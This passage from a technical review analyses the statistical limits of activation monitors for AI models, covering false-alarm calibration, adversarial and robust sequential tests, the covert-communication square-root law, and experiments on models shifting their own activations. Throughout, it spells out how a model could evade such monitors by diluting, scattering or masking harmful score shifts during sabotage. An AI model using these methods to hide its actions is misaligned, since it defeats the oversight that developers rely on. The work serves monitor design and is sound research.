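The examples also have to be independent. Ten thousand tokens from one transcript count as one example, and so do ten attempts at the same task if a false alarm on any of them would trigger a review of the task.

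### Gao's audit of alarm thresholds

Gao tested whether monitors with high AUROCs also produce usable alarms in four settings. One setting, the ten-attempt experiment mentioned earlier, used AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which an agent with software tools reads text containing a planted malicious instruction. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, and Gao's monitor used its activations just after the planted text to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction.

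The agent's behaviour varied between runs, so Gao ran each case ten times. An alarm on any attempt in which the agent behaved safely counted as a false alarm for the case, and an alarm on any attempt in which it carried out the instruction counted as a detection. Seventy-five test cases included at least one safe attempt, 38 included at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 included both. The design fits a service that retries its tasks and reviews each alarm, but it doesn't estimate how a monitor would perform on an agent that makes one attempt.

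In this test, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts missed all 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. Gao's main monitor, which read only the last token, had a lower AUROC of 0.803 but detected two. One reason for these poor results is that ten attempts had to stay below the threshold. A comparison monitor that read the visible text detected 2 of 38 unsafe cases over ten attempts, but 5 of 14 when Gao counted only the first attempt and recalibrated.

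Thirty-eight cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and Gao had set a minimum of 40 before the test. Still, zero detections in 38 cases would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 9%. The study also covers only one small model and one kind of attack, so it isn't evidence that activation monitors generally fail at this task.

Setting the threshold for 10% false alarms increased detections, but the actual false alarm rate was higher than 10%. The main monitor detected 20 of the 38 unsafe cases and gave false alarms on 14 of the 75 safe ones, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result at least this bad would have had a probability of about 0.2%. The test used different user tasks from the calibration set, which was apparently enough to invalidate the threshold.

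An average false-alarm rate can also hide much higher rates on particular kinds of tasks. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The certified limit applies to the mixture of tasks in the calibration set, so people who use one tool may get far more false alarms than people who use another.

Activations were more useful in two other settings. When the monitor had to recognise high-stakes inputs, combining activations with features of the text raised the detection rate at the 5% setting from 38% to 64%. When it had to predict whether a model would refuse a request, the combination raised the rate from 61% to 72%. The fourth setting had only 23 independent harmless cases, so Gao set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874. A developer with so few harmless cases needs more examples before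 switching on an automatic alarm.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these false-alarm guarantees assume that new harmless traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration, or the distribution the developer specified. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends monitoring the stream of scores for changes. After such a change, the developer may have to suspend the old guarantee and calibrate again.

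Further training of the language model can make an existing monitor less effective. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted a linear probe for harmful requests on the base version of Google's Gemma-3 and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. The old probe's AUROC was still 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a probe fitted on the new version. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the old probe detected only 17.5% of harmful requests, while the new one detected 75.1%. A developer who checked only the AUROC after an update might not notice that the monitor was missing most harmful requests.

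A limit on false alarms does not limit misses, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Schirmer and colleagues show that a developer can instead use labelled unsafe examples to calibrate the threshold to limit misses. This worked on mathematical problems, but a low miss rate meant a high false-alarm rate. For deception by a capable model, the harder part may be getting realistic unsafe examples.

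Even a limit on misses applies only to harm that resembles those examples. In the running example, Wald's test is set to miss 5% of harmful transcripts, but only if harm raises each score by 0.1. If a model could halve that shift, the test would detect about 40% of its harmful transcripts. If the model could remove the shift, the test would flag about 1% of them, the same as its false-alarm rate on harmless transcripts. That false-alarm rate would not change in either case, so the developer would see no sign of the problem.

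## What can theory guarantee if the model adapts its scores?

A monitor with enough text is certain to catch a model that shifts its token scores, as long as the harmful scores always stay distinguishable from harmless ones. The model gains little by watching the monitor and adapting. The number of tokens the monitor needs depends on how small the model can make the gap between its harmful scores and the harmless range, and if the model can close that gap, no transcript is long enough to guarantee detection.

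### Two sets of possible scores

To keep the numbers simple, suppose the monitor only marks each token whose score exceeds a cut-off. It marks 8% of tokens in harmless transcripts and 20% in harmful ones. If the developer knows these rates exactly, the evidence in a harmful transcript grows on average by

0.20 ln(0.20/0.08) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.92) = 0.071

per token. This is a KL divergence in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. An ordinary sequential test with a 1% false-alarm rate waits for evidence worth a factor of 100, or ln 100 = 4.6 nats, which takes about 64 tokens.

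Real rates vary with topic and style, and a model might change them on purpose. Suppose the rate is between 5% and 10% in harmless transcripts and between 12% and 30% in harmful ones. In adversarial hypothesis testing, an adversary sees all earlier results before each token and picks any rate in the range for that kind of transcript. For example, in a harmful transcript it might keep the rate at 30% but drop it to 12% whenever the evidence approaches the alarm threshold.

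The adversary is the model in a harmful transcript. In a harmless one, it stands for anything that makes scores vary, such as a user who changes the subject. The monitor has to keep both error rates low whatever the adversary does.

### Why watching the monitor hardly helps

Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2013), in *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements*, worked out how fast errors can shrink in this game. Their theorem applies when the sets of harmful and harmless distributions are both closed (they include their boundaries) and convex (they include every mixture of their members). If the miss rate is capped at a fixed level, the lowest possible false-alarm rate over n tokens falls roughly as exp(−Dn), where D is the smallest KL divergence from any harmful distribution to any harmless one.

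In the example, the closest rates are 12% and 10%, so

D = 0.12 ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.90) = 0.0021

Accumulating evidence worth a factor of 100 now takes about 2,190 tokens instead of 64. The adversary can cause this delay without seeing the past, by keeping the rate at 12% throughout.

Brandão and colleagues illustrate this with coins. One kind lands heads at most a third of the time and the other at least two thirds. Telling the two kinds apart is no harder than telling a coin that lands heads exactly one third of the time from one that does so exactly two thirds of the time, no matter how an adversary switches between coins of the same kind. Likewise, the monitor marks the next token with probability at most 10% in a harmless transcript and at least 12% in a harmful one, whatever happened before.

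The theorem describes very long transcripts, so an adaptive adversary may still gain some advantage at a given length. For the example, the simple inequality in the proof gives no guarantee below about 30,000 tokens. If we count the marked tokens directly, a test of about 3,800 tokens is enough to keep false alarms to 1% and misses to 5% against every strategy.

A real model may also be a less capable adversary than the theory assumes. In an experiment in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a language model received the formula for a likelihood-ratio test and a summary of earlier results, and chose how many interventions to make in each wave of trials. In the first attempt, a misleading sentence in the prompt led the model to conclude that the game ended once the test had certified the system. A limit on output length also left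 two of its five calls without a reply. But hiding the scores, or relying on the model to misuse them, doesn't improve the worst case, because a model needs no feedback to keep a steady rate of 12%.

### How the test works

The monitor can run a likelihood-ratio test for the closest pair, as if marked tokens appeared at a rate of 10% in every harmless transcript and 12% in every harmful one. Each marked token then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.12/0.10 = 1.2, and each unmarked token by 0.88/0.90, or about 0.978.

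This limits false alarms. At a harmless rate of 10%, each token multiplies the likelihood ratio by an average of 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90 × 0.978 = 1, and at any lower rate the average is below 1. So whatever harmless rate up to 10% the adversary picks next, the ratio doesn't grow on average, which makes it a supermartingale. It is therefore an e-process, and by Ville's inequality it reaches 100 in at most 1% of harmless transcripts.

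The test also makes steady progress on harmful transcripts. The logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 0.0021 per token at a rate of 12%, 0.018 at 20% and 0.039 at 30%. For convex sets in general, this minimum drift follows from the Pythagorean inequality for KL divergence. If q* and p* are the closest harmful and harmless distributions, every other harmful distribution q satisfies

D(q‖p*) ≥ D(q‖q*) + D(q*‖p*)

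The average gain per token is D(q‖p*) − D(q‖q*), so it is at least D(q*‖p*). At a rate of 20%, for instance, the gain is 0.044 − 0.026 = 0.018, well above the minimum of 0.0021. An adversary can lower the gain to the minimum, which slows the test but doesn't stop it.

No other test can guarantee faster progress, because the adversary can always choose the closest pair of distributions, and then the limits on distinguishing two known distributions apply.

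Using one pair of distributions to represent two sets of them comes from robust statistics. *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities* (Huber and Strassen, 1973) showed that, for many common ways of describing approximate knowledge, the test with the best worst-case performance is an ordinary Neyman-Pearson test between two fixed distributions, called the least favourable pair.

### Limiting false alarms and misses together

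Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, extended the theory to tests that can stop at any token and either raise an alarm or clear the transcript. They proved that, as the error rates become very small, every such test satisfies

E₀ · E₁ ≤ D(q₁*‖p₁*) · D(p₀*‖q₀*)

Here p is a harmless distribution and q is a harmful one. The table gives the value of each term in the example, for a test with 1% false alarms and 5% misses. The values leave out the amount by which the last token carries the evidence past the threshold.

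| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| E₀ | ln(1/false-alarm rate) divided by the average number of tokens read in harmless transcripts | 0.0031 |
| E₁ | ln(1/miss rate) divided by the average number of tokens read in harmful transcripts | 0.0014 |
| D(q₁*‖p₁*) | Smallest rate at which evidence of harm builds up in harmful transcripts | 0.0021 |
| D(p₀*‖q₀*) | Smallest rate at which evidence of harmlessness builds up in harmless transcripts | 0.0020 |

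All the error rates and averages are for the worst adversary. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so the closest pair in one direction, (p₁*, q₁*), can differ from the closest pair in the other, (p₀*, q₀*). In the example, both pairs are 10% and 12%.

The test that reaches this limit keeps two running totals. One adds up the evidence of harm, using the pair (p₁*, q₁*), and the other adds up the evidence of harmlessness, using (p₀*, q₀*). The monitor raises an alarm if the harm total reaches its threshold first, and clears the transcript if the harmlessness total does. For the error rates in the table, the thresholds are ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and ln 20 ≈ 3.0. The monitor then reads about 2,190 tokens of a harmful transcript and 1,500 of a harmless one.

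The theorem limits the product of the two exponents because the developer can trade one for the other. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.01% doubles the alarm threshold, which doubles the number of tokens the monitor reads in harmful transcripts. It still reads about 1,500 tokens in harmless ones. E₀ therefore doubles, E₁ halves and their product stays the same.

For a fixed-length test that has to reduce false alarms and misses equally fast, Brandão and colleagues' theorem for this case gives an exponent of only about 0.0005 for each error in the example. A sequential test can achieve about 0.002 for both at once, so its error rates fall roughly four times as fast.

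### The price of preparing for the worst

*Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) describes worst-case tests as tolerating uncertainty instead of reducing it. These tests have the same form as ordinary detectors, so they can often replace them directly. Critics call the approach too conservative, and Fauß and colleagues agree that the criticism is sometimes justified.

The next table gives the average number of tokens needed for evidence worth a factor of 100 when harmless rates can range from 5% to 10%. The last row is an ideal that requires knowing the actual harmful rate in advance.

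| Test designed for | Harmful rate 12% | Harmful rate 20% | Harmful rate 30% | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% against 20% | Usually never | 64 | 26 | 7% |
| 10% against 12% | 2,190 | 249 | 118 | 1% |
| 10% against the actual rate | 2,190 | 104 | 30 | 1% |

The test in the first row quickly detects an ordinary harmful transcript but fails when the rate is 12%. Its total falls by an average of 0.013 per token, because 12% is closer to 8% than to 20% in KL divergence, and at most 38% of these transcripts ever set off an alarm. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas give the general condition for this failure in fixed-length tests. The error exponent is zero when the true distribution falls on the wrong side of the test's threshold, as measured by its KL divergences from the two assumed distributions.

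A test can also estimate the actual rate as it runs. The test in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) estimates the distribution from past observations and uses that estimate to bet against the harmless set. Over very long runs, evidence grows as fast as it would if the distribution were known from the start. For observations with two possible values, having to estimate the distribution reduces the evidence gathered over n tokens by at most ln(n + 1) nats on average.

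That loss is large when the developer wants only 4.6 nats of evidence. At a harmful rate of 20%, the bound guarantees this much on average after about 226 tokens, only slightly sooner than the closest-pair test, which needs 249. At 12%, the bound guarantees it after about 6,360 tokens, while the closest-pair test needs 2,190. The actual loss may be smaller than the bound, and learning helps more when alarm limits are stricter. The speed guarantee assumes that the harmful rate stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to a model that changes its rate.

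### Limiting the influence of single tokens

A few extreme scores can also mislead a monitor. In the earlier example where harm raises each token score by 0.1 standard deviations, a score of x adds 0.1x − 0.005 to the evidence. A single score of −50 would cancel the average evidence from 1,000 harmful tokens, and a score of 47 would raise an alarm by itself. Such extreme values practically never occur when scores follow a bell curve, but a probe might produce them on strange input.

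Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, solved this problem by limiting what each observation can contribute. If p₁(x)/p₀(x) is the likelihood ratio of a score, with p₁ for harm and p₀ for no harm, the monitor multiplies the total by

max(c′, min(c″, p₁(x)/p₀(x)))

instead, where c′ and c″ are fixed lower and upper limits. With suitable limits, the test has the best possible worst-case performance when the true distributions lie within a small distance of the assumed ones.

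Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, adapted the method to guarantee a chosen false-alarm rate at any stopping time. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks each disturbance after seeing the earlier scores, as long as no disturbance changes the probability of any event by more than ε. This covers an adversary who replaces a fraction ε of the scores with arbitrary values or shifts every score slightly.

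The method requires ε to be less than half the total variation distance between the harmless and harmful distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. Beyond that limit, the same distribution can be a disturbed version of either one. When harm raises scores by 0.1, the distance is about 0.04, so ε must be below 2%. Shifting every score by 0.05 reaches this limit, because raising harmless scores by 0.05 and lowering harmful scores by 0.05 gives them the same average.

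The protection also slows the detection of weak signals. With ε = 1%, the best limits keep each token's contribution between −0.049 and 0.049. The evidence grows by 0.0009 per token in the worst case, compared with 0.005 for an ordinary test without disturbance. Accumulating evidence worth a factor of 100 therefore takes about 5,100 tokens instead of 921.

In simulations by Saha and Ramdas, the robust test behaved well when about 1% of the data was wild outliers, while the ordinary test fluctuated erratically. On clean data, the robust test accumulated evidence more slowly, but the difference shrank as ε decreased. Their signal was a shift of one standard deviation, ten times as large as the one in the example, and the outliers were random rather than strategic.

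In *Robust Sequential Testing*, Quang examined weaker signals by letting the two distributions approach each other. In this case, Huber's pair remains the right basis for a sequential test only if the contamination shrinks along with the signal. A developer can't assume that a model will tamper less just because the probe is weak.

Limiting contributions therefore helps mainly against rare extreme scores. It does little against a model that lowers every score slightly, because this removes evidence without producing extreme scores.

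### Do language models meet the assumptions?

The theorems assume that the harmless and harmful sets don't overlap. Pan, Li and Tan (2022), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*, ensure this by limiting how far the adversary can disturb the distributions. The decision maker knows the limit, which is small enough to keep the disturbed distributions apart. They also found that the decision maker does better if the adversary has to use the same disturbance under every hypothesis. A model that lowered its scores equally on harmless and harmful work would resemble this restricted adversary, and the developer could largely correct for the shift by lowering the threshold.

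Activation monitors may violate this assumption before any model tries to evade them. In the earlier example with a baseline offset of 0.1, about 16% of harmless transcripts average at least as high as a typical harmful one. A monitor can still catch some harmful transcripts under ordinary conditions, but it has no worst-case guarantee.

Mixing different kinds of harmless text can increase the overlap with harmful transcripts. Suppose the monitor marks 5% of tokens in harmless prose, 25% in harmless code and 15% in harmful transcripts. A harmless transcript with equal amounts of prose and code also has a rate of 15%. Brandão and colleagues give the same example with coins: an adversary who chooses at random for each flip between coins with chances of one third and two thirds produces results that look exactly like those of a fair coin. More generally, *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves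 that tests based on supermartingales have no power against any process that switches between harmless distributions. A monitor that can recognise code may avoid this problem by using separate rates for code and prose.

Correlation between neighbouring tokens makes the theory harder to apply. Each token may depend on earlier ones, but the rate given all earlier results must stay within its set. Suppose the overall harmless rate is 8% and the marks on adjacent tokens have a correlation of 0.9. The chance of a mark is then about 91% after a marked token and 0.8% after an unmarked one. A set that includes both values would also include every harmful rate. The developer could instead treat each block of several hundred tokens as a single observation, which would depend much less on the one before it.

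The developer also has to know the sets. They can measure the highest harmless rate on familiar tasks, though new tasks may exceed it. The lowest harmful rate is much harder to establish. Test examples show how existing models score when they misbehave, but a model trying to evade the monitor would lower this rate. If it were 11% instead of 12%, the monitor would need about 8,500 tokens instead of 2,190. At 10.1%, it would need about 830,000.

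The least realistic assumption is probably that every token of a harmful transcript comes from the harmful set. An agent that sabotages a project may spend most of its time on ordinary work. If 10% of its tokens have a rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of 8%, the overall rate is 9.2%, which is within the harmless range. This is the dilution problem again, and the minimum drift no longer applies.

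The theory also covers harm that starts partway through and then continues. Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009) showed in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* that a least favourable pair also gives the best worst-case test for this problem, under a condition similar to Huber's. The monitor can then use this pair to run CUSUM, the running total that restarts at zero. But a model that keeps returning to harmless work can end each harmful stretch before the total reaches the threshold.

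If a model can do all its harmful work while producing scores with the same distribution as those of harmless transcripts, no aggregation rule or stopping rule helps. The monitor's alarms depend only on the scores, so they are equally frequent in both cases. A monitor with a false-alarm limit of 1% therefore catches at most 1% of such harmful transcripts, however long they are.

Whether a model can do this is an empirical question. The earlier tests in which lies scored lower than honest answers show that harmful text can get low probe scores even when the model isn't trying to evade the probe. But a model might be able to keep its scores low during a short lie and not during a long act of sabotage, where it also has to complete the task. Researchers need to measure how low a model can keep its scores while still succeeding at the harmful task, and compare those scores with the highest ones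 on similar harmless work.

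## How much can stay hidden as a transcript grows?

A monitor that has the exact distribution of harmless token scores will eventually detect any fixed shift in those scores. To stay hidden, a model has to make the shift per token smaller as the transcript gets longer, and the total shift it can hide grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. This limit, which comes from the theory of covert communication, no longer holds if the harmless distribution is uncertain, because a model can then hide the same small shift at every token, however long the transcript is.

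### The square-root law in radio

Covert communication means sending a message without anyone noticing the transmission. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a prisoner with a phone. The guard doesn't care what she says, but he will take the phone away if he detects her transmitting.

In the standard setting, a sender, Alice, transmits n numbers to a receiver, Bob. A watcher, Willie, receives the same numbers with random noise added and has to decide whether they contain a signal. If Willie ignores the data and guesses, his false-alarm and miss rates add up to 1. The transmission is well hidden if the two rates add up to nearly 1 even when he uses the best possible test.

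*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves that Alice can send on the order of √n bits in n transmissions while keeping this sum as close to 1 as she likes. If she tries to send more than that, then as n grows, either Willie detects her almost certainly or Bob can't decode the message reliably. So the number of hidden bits per transmission falls towards zero, even though the total keeps growing.

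The first half of the proof shows that √n bits can stay hidden. Suppose the noise has variance σ² and Alice adds a signal with average power P. Willie then receives numbers with variance σ² + P instead of σ². The KL divergence between these two cases, which measures how fast his evidence builds up, is about

P² / (4σ⁴)

per transmission. Because the power is squared, halving it reduces the evidence to a quarter. Over n transmissions the evidence adds up to nP²/(4σ⁴), which stays constant if Alice lowers her power in proportion to 1/√n. A general inequality then limits how well any test can do with that much evidence. For a weak signal, the information that reaches Bob is proportional to nP, so it grows in proportion to √n.

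Suppose the noise variance is 1 for both Bob and Willie, and Alice keeps the sum of Willie's error rates at 0.9 or more. The proof then allows her a power of 0.28/√n, which is enough to send at most about 20 bits in 10,000 transmissions, or about 200 in a million.

The second half shows that Alice can't do better. Willie only has to average the squares of the numbers he receives. Without a signal, this average is close to σ², with a standard deviation of σ²√(2/n). If Alice's power shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, it becomes many times larger than this standard deviation as n grows, and Willie detects it without knowing anything about her code. If she keeps her power low enough to avoid this, the signal is too weak for Bob to decode more than about √n bits.

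*Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) extends the law from bell-curve noise to many other kinds. For these, the shape of the noise affects only how many bits Alice can hide for a given √n. But if the noise is spread evenly over a fixed range, she can't hide anything, because a signal would sometimes push a value outside that range.

### The same law in steganography

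Steganography hides a message by slightly altering an ordinary file, such as a photograph. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested four detection methods on files and messages of different sizes, and found that the amount a file could safely hide closely followed the square root of the file's size. A photograph with four times as many pixels could therefore hide only about twice as much.

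*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proved the law for files in which each element depends on the one before it, provided the alterations are independent of each other. This is relevant to token scores because neighbouring scores are also correlated. The paper also describes the same pattern for both a single large file and a batch of smaller ones.

In such files, a sender can safely alter about √n of the n elements. Bash and colleagues explain that these alterations can hide on the order of √n log n bits, somewhat more than √n, because the receiver gets the file without noise and efficient codes can store several bits per alteration. Both laws hold because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change.

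### From radio power to token scores

Each token in a transcript corresponds to one transmission, and the ordinary fluctuation of the scores corresponds to the noise. The shift in a token's score corresponds to Alice's power, not to the numbers she sends, which are positive as often as negative and so leave Willie's average unchanged.

If scores fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 1, a shift of δ at each of n tokens gives a separation of δ√n. At a separation of 0.5, the false-alarm and miss rates of the monitor's best test add up to 0.80, and the monitor detects only 3.4% of harmful transcripts at a 1% false-alarm rate. To stay at or below this separation, a model has to limit δ to 0.5/√n.

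| Tokens | Largest shift per token | Total shift | Share of tokens that could have a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 50 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 500 | 0.5% |

The last column is for a model that can't reduce the shift below 0.1 while it does harm, but can choose how often to do harm. Bash and colleagues describe a similar scheme for radio, in which Alice transmits at a fixed power but only at about √n moments, which she and Bob have picked at random in advance. The model has to scatter its harmful tokens in the same way. If it put all 5,000 in a row in a million-token transcript, the separation within that passage would be about 7, and a monitor that averages over windows of about 5,000 tokens would detect it.

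The limit applies to all the text that the monitor combines, so it becomes stricter if the monitor pools transcripts. Suppose a model shifts its scores by 0.005 in each of 100 transcripts of 10,000 tokens. The separation is 0.5 in each transcript but 5 across all 100, so a monitor that pools them would almost certainly detect the shift. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, make the same point about radio, where a sender can't reuse a covert code because each repetition makes detection more likely.

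Correlation between neighbouring tokens lets a model hide a larger shift per token, but that shift must still shrink at the same rate as the transcript grows. With the correlation of 0.9 from the earlier example, 10,000 tokens count as about 526 independent ones, so a model could hide a shift of 0.022 per token instead of 0.005. In a transcript 100 times as long, it would still have to reduce the shift to about a tenth of that.

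### When the watcher doesn't know the noise level

The law assumes that Willie knows exactly how strong the noise is. If he doesn't, a strong reading could mean either that Alice is transmitting or that his receiver is noisier than he thought. With more data he can measure the total power more precisely, but he still can't tell how much of it is noise. This lets Alice transmit at constant power and send a number of bits proportional to n.

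*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much power Alice can hide from Willie, a watcher with unlimited data. Earlier work assumed that the noise was always at the worst level for Willie. If the noise can be up to 1 decibel above or below its usual level (from 21% below to 26% above), that assumption lets Alice hide a signal with 46% of the usual noise power. The 2016 paper instead averages over the possible noise levels, and finds that Alice can hide only 3.7% of the usual noise power if Willie's error rates must add up to at least 0.9 on average. At 46%, Willie would detect her almost every time by setting his threshold at the highest possible noise level.

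A baseline offset creates the same kind of uncertainty for an activation monitor. If the offset varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 0.1, a steady shift of 0.05 never gives a separation above 0.5, however long the transcript is. The table shows the total shift a model could hide at this separation.

| Tokens | Baseline known exactly | Baseline offset of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 7 |
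| 10,000 | 50 | 502 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 50,000 |

At 100 tokens the offset hardly matters, because random fluctuations alone hide almost as much. At a million tokens, the offset lets a model hide 100 times as much as the fluctuations alone would.

### Can the watcher learn the noise level?

Willie may be able to learn the noise level from periods when Alice is silent. *Covert communications when the warden does not know the background noise power* (2016) considers the case where Willie observes many time slots, only some of which Alice may use. In that case, he can often hold her to the √n limit again.

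Willie can't use quiet slots to estimate the noise in the slot he is testing if the noise changes from one slot to the next. In *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016) added a jammer that broadcasts noise at a new random power in each slot, without knowing whether Alice is transmitting. They proved that Alice can then transmit covertly at a constant power, even if Willie knows all the probabilities involved and uses the best possible test.

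Whether a developer can restore the √n limit therefore depends on where the offset comes from. An update to the language model might raise all transcripts' scores by the same amount, which the developer can measure on harmless transcripts and subtract. An offset that depends on a conversation's topic is more like the jammer, because the developer can't learn its value in one conversation from other conversations.

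Sobers and colleagues also mention a jammer that coordinates with Alice. It turns its noise down when she starts transmitting and back up when she stops, so Willie sees no change. A model that lowered its scores just enough to cancel the effect of harm would also hide the change, and knowing the baseline wouldn't help the monitor detect it.

Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, studied a much better informed Willie, who knows the timing, the protocol and the calibration of his equipment. He uses this knowledge to estimate every known signal, subtracts the estimate and tests what is left. If what is left when there is no covert message is bell-curve noise of known variance, the √n law holds, and the number of bits Alice can hide is proportional to that variance. For example, if errors in the subtraction raise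 the variance by 25%, she can hide 25% more bits at any length. If Willie remains unsure of the variance, the result no longer applies, and the number of hidden bits may grow in proportion to n.

Subtracting the average score of matched harmless transcripts has the same limitation, because it usually leaves part of the offset. If the subtraction reduces the offset from 0.1 to 0.05, a model could still hide a steady shift of 0.025, down from 0.05, however long the transcript.

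Ahmadi and colleagues also found that when the noise varies over time, Alice can hide the most power in total by using much more of it when the noise is strongest. By the same reasoning, if token scores fluctuate twice as much on computer code as on prose, a model would hide the largest total shift by shifting scores four times as much per token in code as in prose. A developer should therefore measure the detection rate separately on the kinds of text where the probe is noisiest.

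### When a signal can look exactly like silence

Alice can escape the √n limit even when Willie knows the noise perfectly, if some mixture of her signals looks exactly like silence. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Willie sees only zeros and ones, which are equally likely when Alice is silent. Alice has two signals. The first usually produces a zero, and the second usually produces a one. If she uses them equally often in a random order, zeros and ones remain equally likely, so she can communicate at the channel's full capacity.

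In *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026) worked out when such imitation is possible. If Willie sees only two possible outputs, it requires the rate of ones during silence to lie between the lowest and highest rates that Alice's other signals produce. In the earlier example, a monitor marks 8% of harmless tokens. If a model can do harm with some tokens that have a 4% chance of being marked and others that have a 12% chance, an equal mixture in random order also gives 8%, so the monitor can't detect the harm by counting marks.

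ZivariFard and colleagues found that imitation becomes possible on more channels as Alice has more signals to choose from relative to the number of outputs Willie can distinguish. A probe reduces a whole activation to one score, so very different activations can probably get the same score. However, the theorem doesn't establish whether a language model can produce the right mixture while doing harm.

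### Where the analogy is weak

The law's limits on a hidden shift also apply to token scores when the assumptions about the scores hold, because the mathematics of detection is the same. In radio, a limit on power also limits the message, because Bob can't decode much information from a weak signal. But a limit on the score shift doesn't limit harm in the same way. If a probe hardly responds to some kind of sabotage, a model could do a great deal of it with only a small total shift.

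A single damaging act may also need few tokens. Suppose a command that deletes a company's backups is 20 tokens long and raises each token's score by 0.1. The total shift is 2, which is within the limit of 5 for a 100-token transcript. The limit for 10,000 tokens would allow 25 such commands. The law therefore matters most for harm that has to continue for a long time, such as deceiving a user throughout a project.

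The law also assumes that Willie knows when Alice would transmit, as *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) points out. A monitor usually doesn't know which part of a transcript might be harmful, which helps the model, but often not by much. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, if Alice secretly picks one of T time slots of length n, she can hide on the order of √(n log T) bits, as long as this is less than n.

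Other assumptions make the law too favourable to the model. The law assumes that Alice and Bob share a secret code that makes her signal look like noise to Willie. If Willie knew the code, he could detect the message by decoding it, as Bob does. A model that deletes backups has no secret code to hide the command, which appears in the transcript. A monitor that reads the text might recognise it whatever the probe's scores are.

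Alice also knows how much noise there is in Willie's observations, or at least a minimum level. Without this knowledge, Bash and colleagues guarantee only that the amount of information she can hide grows more slowly than √n. A model would similarly need an estimate of how much the probe's scores fluctuate, possibly without access to the probe. It would then have to control its activations precisely enough to keep the average shift over 10,000 tokens within 0.005 standard deviations.

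## Can language models shift their own activations?

Language models can shift their own activations, but they are much better at strengthening a signal than at hiding one. When researchers told 25 open models to think about a concept, all of them strengthened it in their activations, often by a large amount. When told not to think about it, most only reduced it to about its normal level. Feedback had much less effect. When ten open models were shown a running score while their words were held fixed, three moved the score in the instructed direction, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. None of the eight models tested against safety monitors could lower a monitor's score. Training can shift activations further. Models trained against a fixed probe learned to evade it while still giving harmful answers.

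### Scores as feedback

Much of the research borrows from neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the technique to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They showed a model many example sentences, each labeled 0 or 1, and told it to imitate one of the labels. To assign the labels, they averaged the model's own activations over each sentence, measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction, and split the results into two classes.

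In one version of the task, the model wrote the new sentence itself. Its activations moved in the requested direction, and the effect grew with the number of examples. The effect was largest for a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and smaller for directions that had no clear meaning and accounted for little of the variation in activations. In another version, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model couldn't shift its activations by choosing suitable words. The effect was much smaller but still present. Ji-An and colleagues warned that models might use this ability to evade activation monitors.

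*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) objected that a model could succeed without any access to its activations. If kind sentences are labeled 1 and cruel ones 0, the model only has to write another kind sentence, and anyone reading the conversation could do the same. Having the researchers supply the sentence doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may have been preparing to write something kind when their sentence replaced its reply, and traces of that plan could remain in its activations.

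In their own test, Aoki and colleagues told four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model saw a score from 0 to 100 and tried to raise it, without knowing what it measured. The score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth. In some sessions, a higher probe output gave a higher score. In others, a lower output did, and in the rest the scores were random.

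Aoki and colleagues made 120 comparisons across models, datasets and layers, half using the probe's output and half using the model's own judgment of the sentence. Forty-five comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, but 24 of these came from the sentiment dataset, and one model, Qwen3-8B, accounted for 19. The differences were always below 0.5 standard deviations, which the researchers call small.

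That description is reasonable by the usual convention, but less reassuring when a monitor adds up scores. In the running example, harm raises each token score by only 0.1 standard deviations, so a shift far below 0.5 could cancel that increase.

### Choosing words or changing activations

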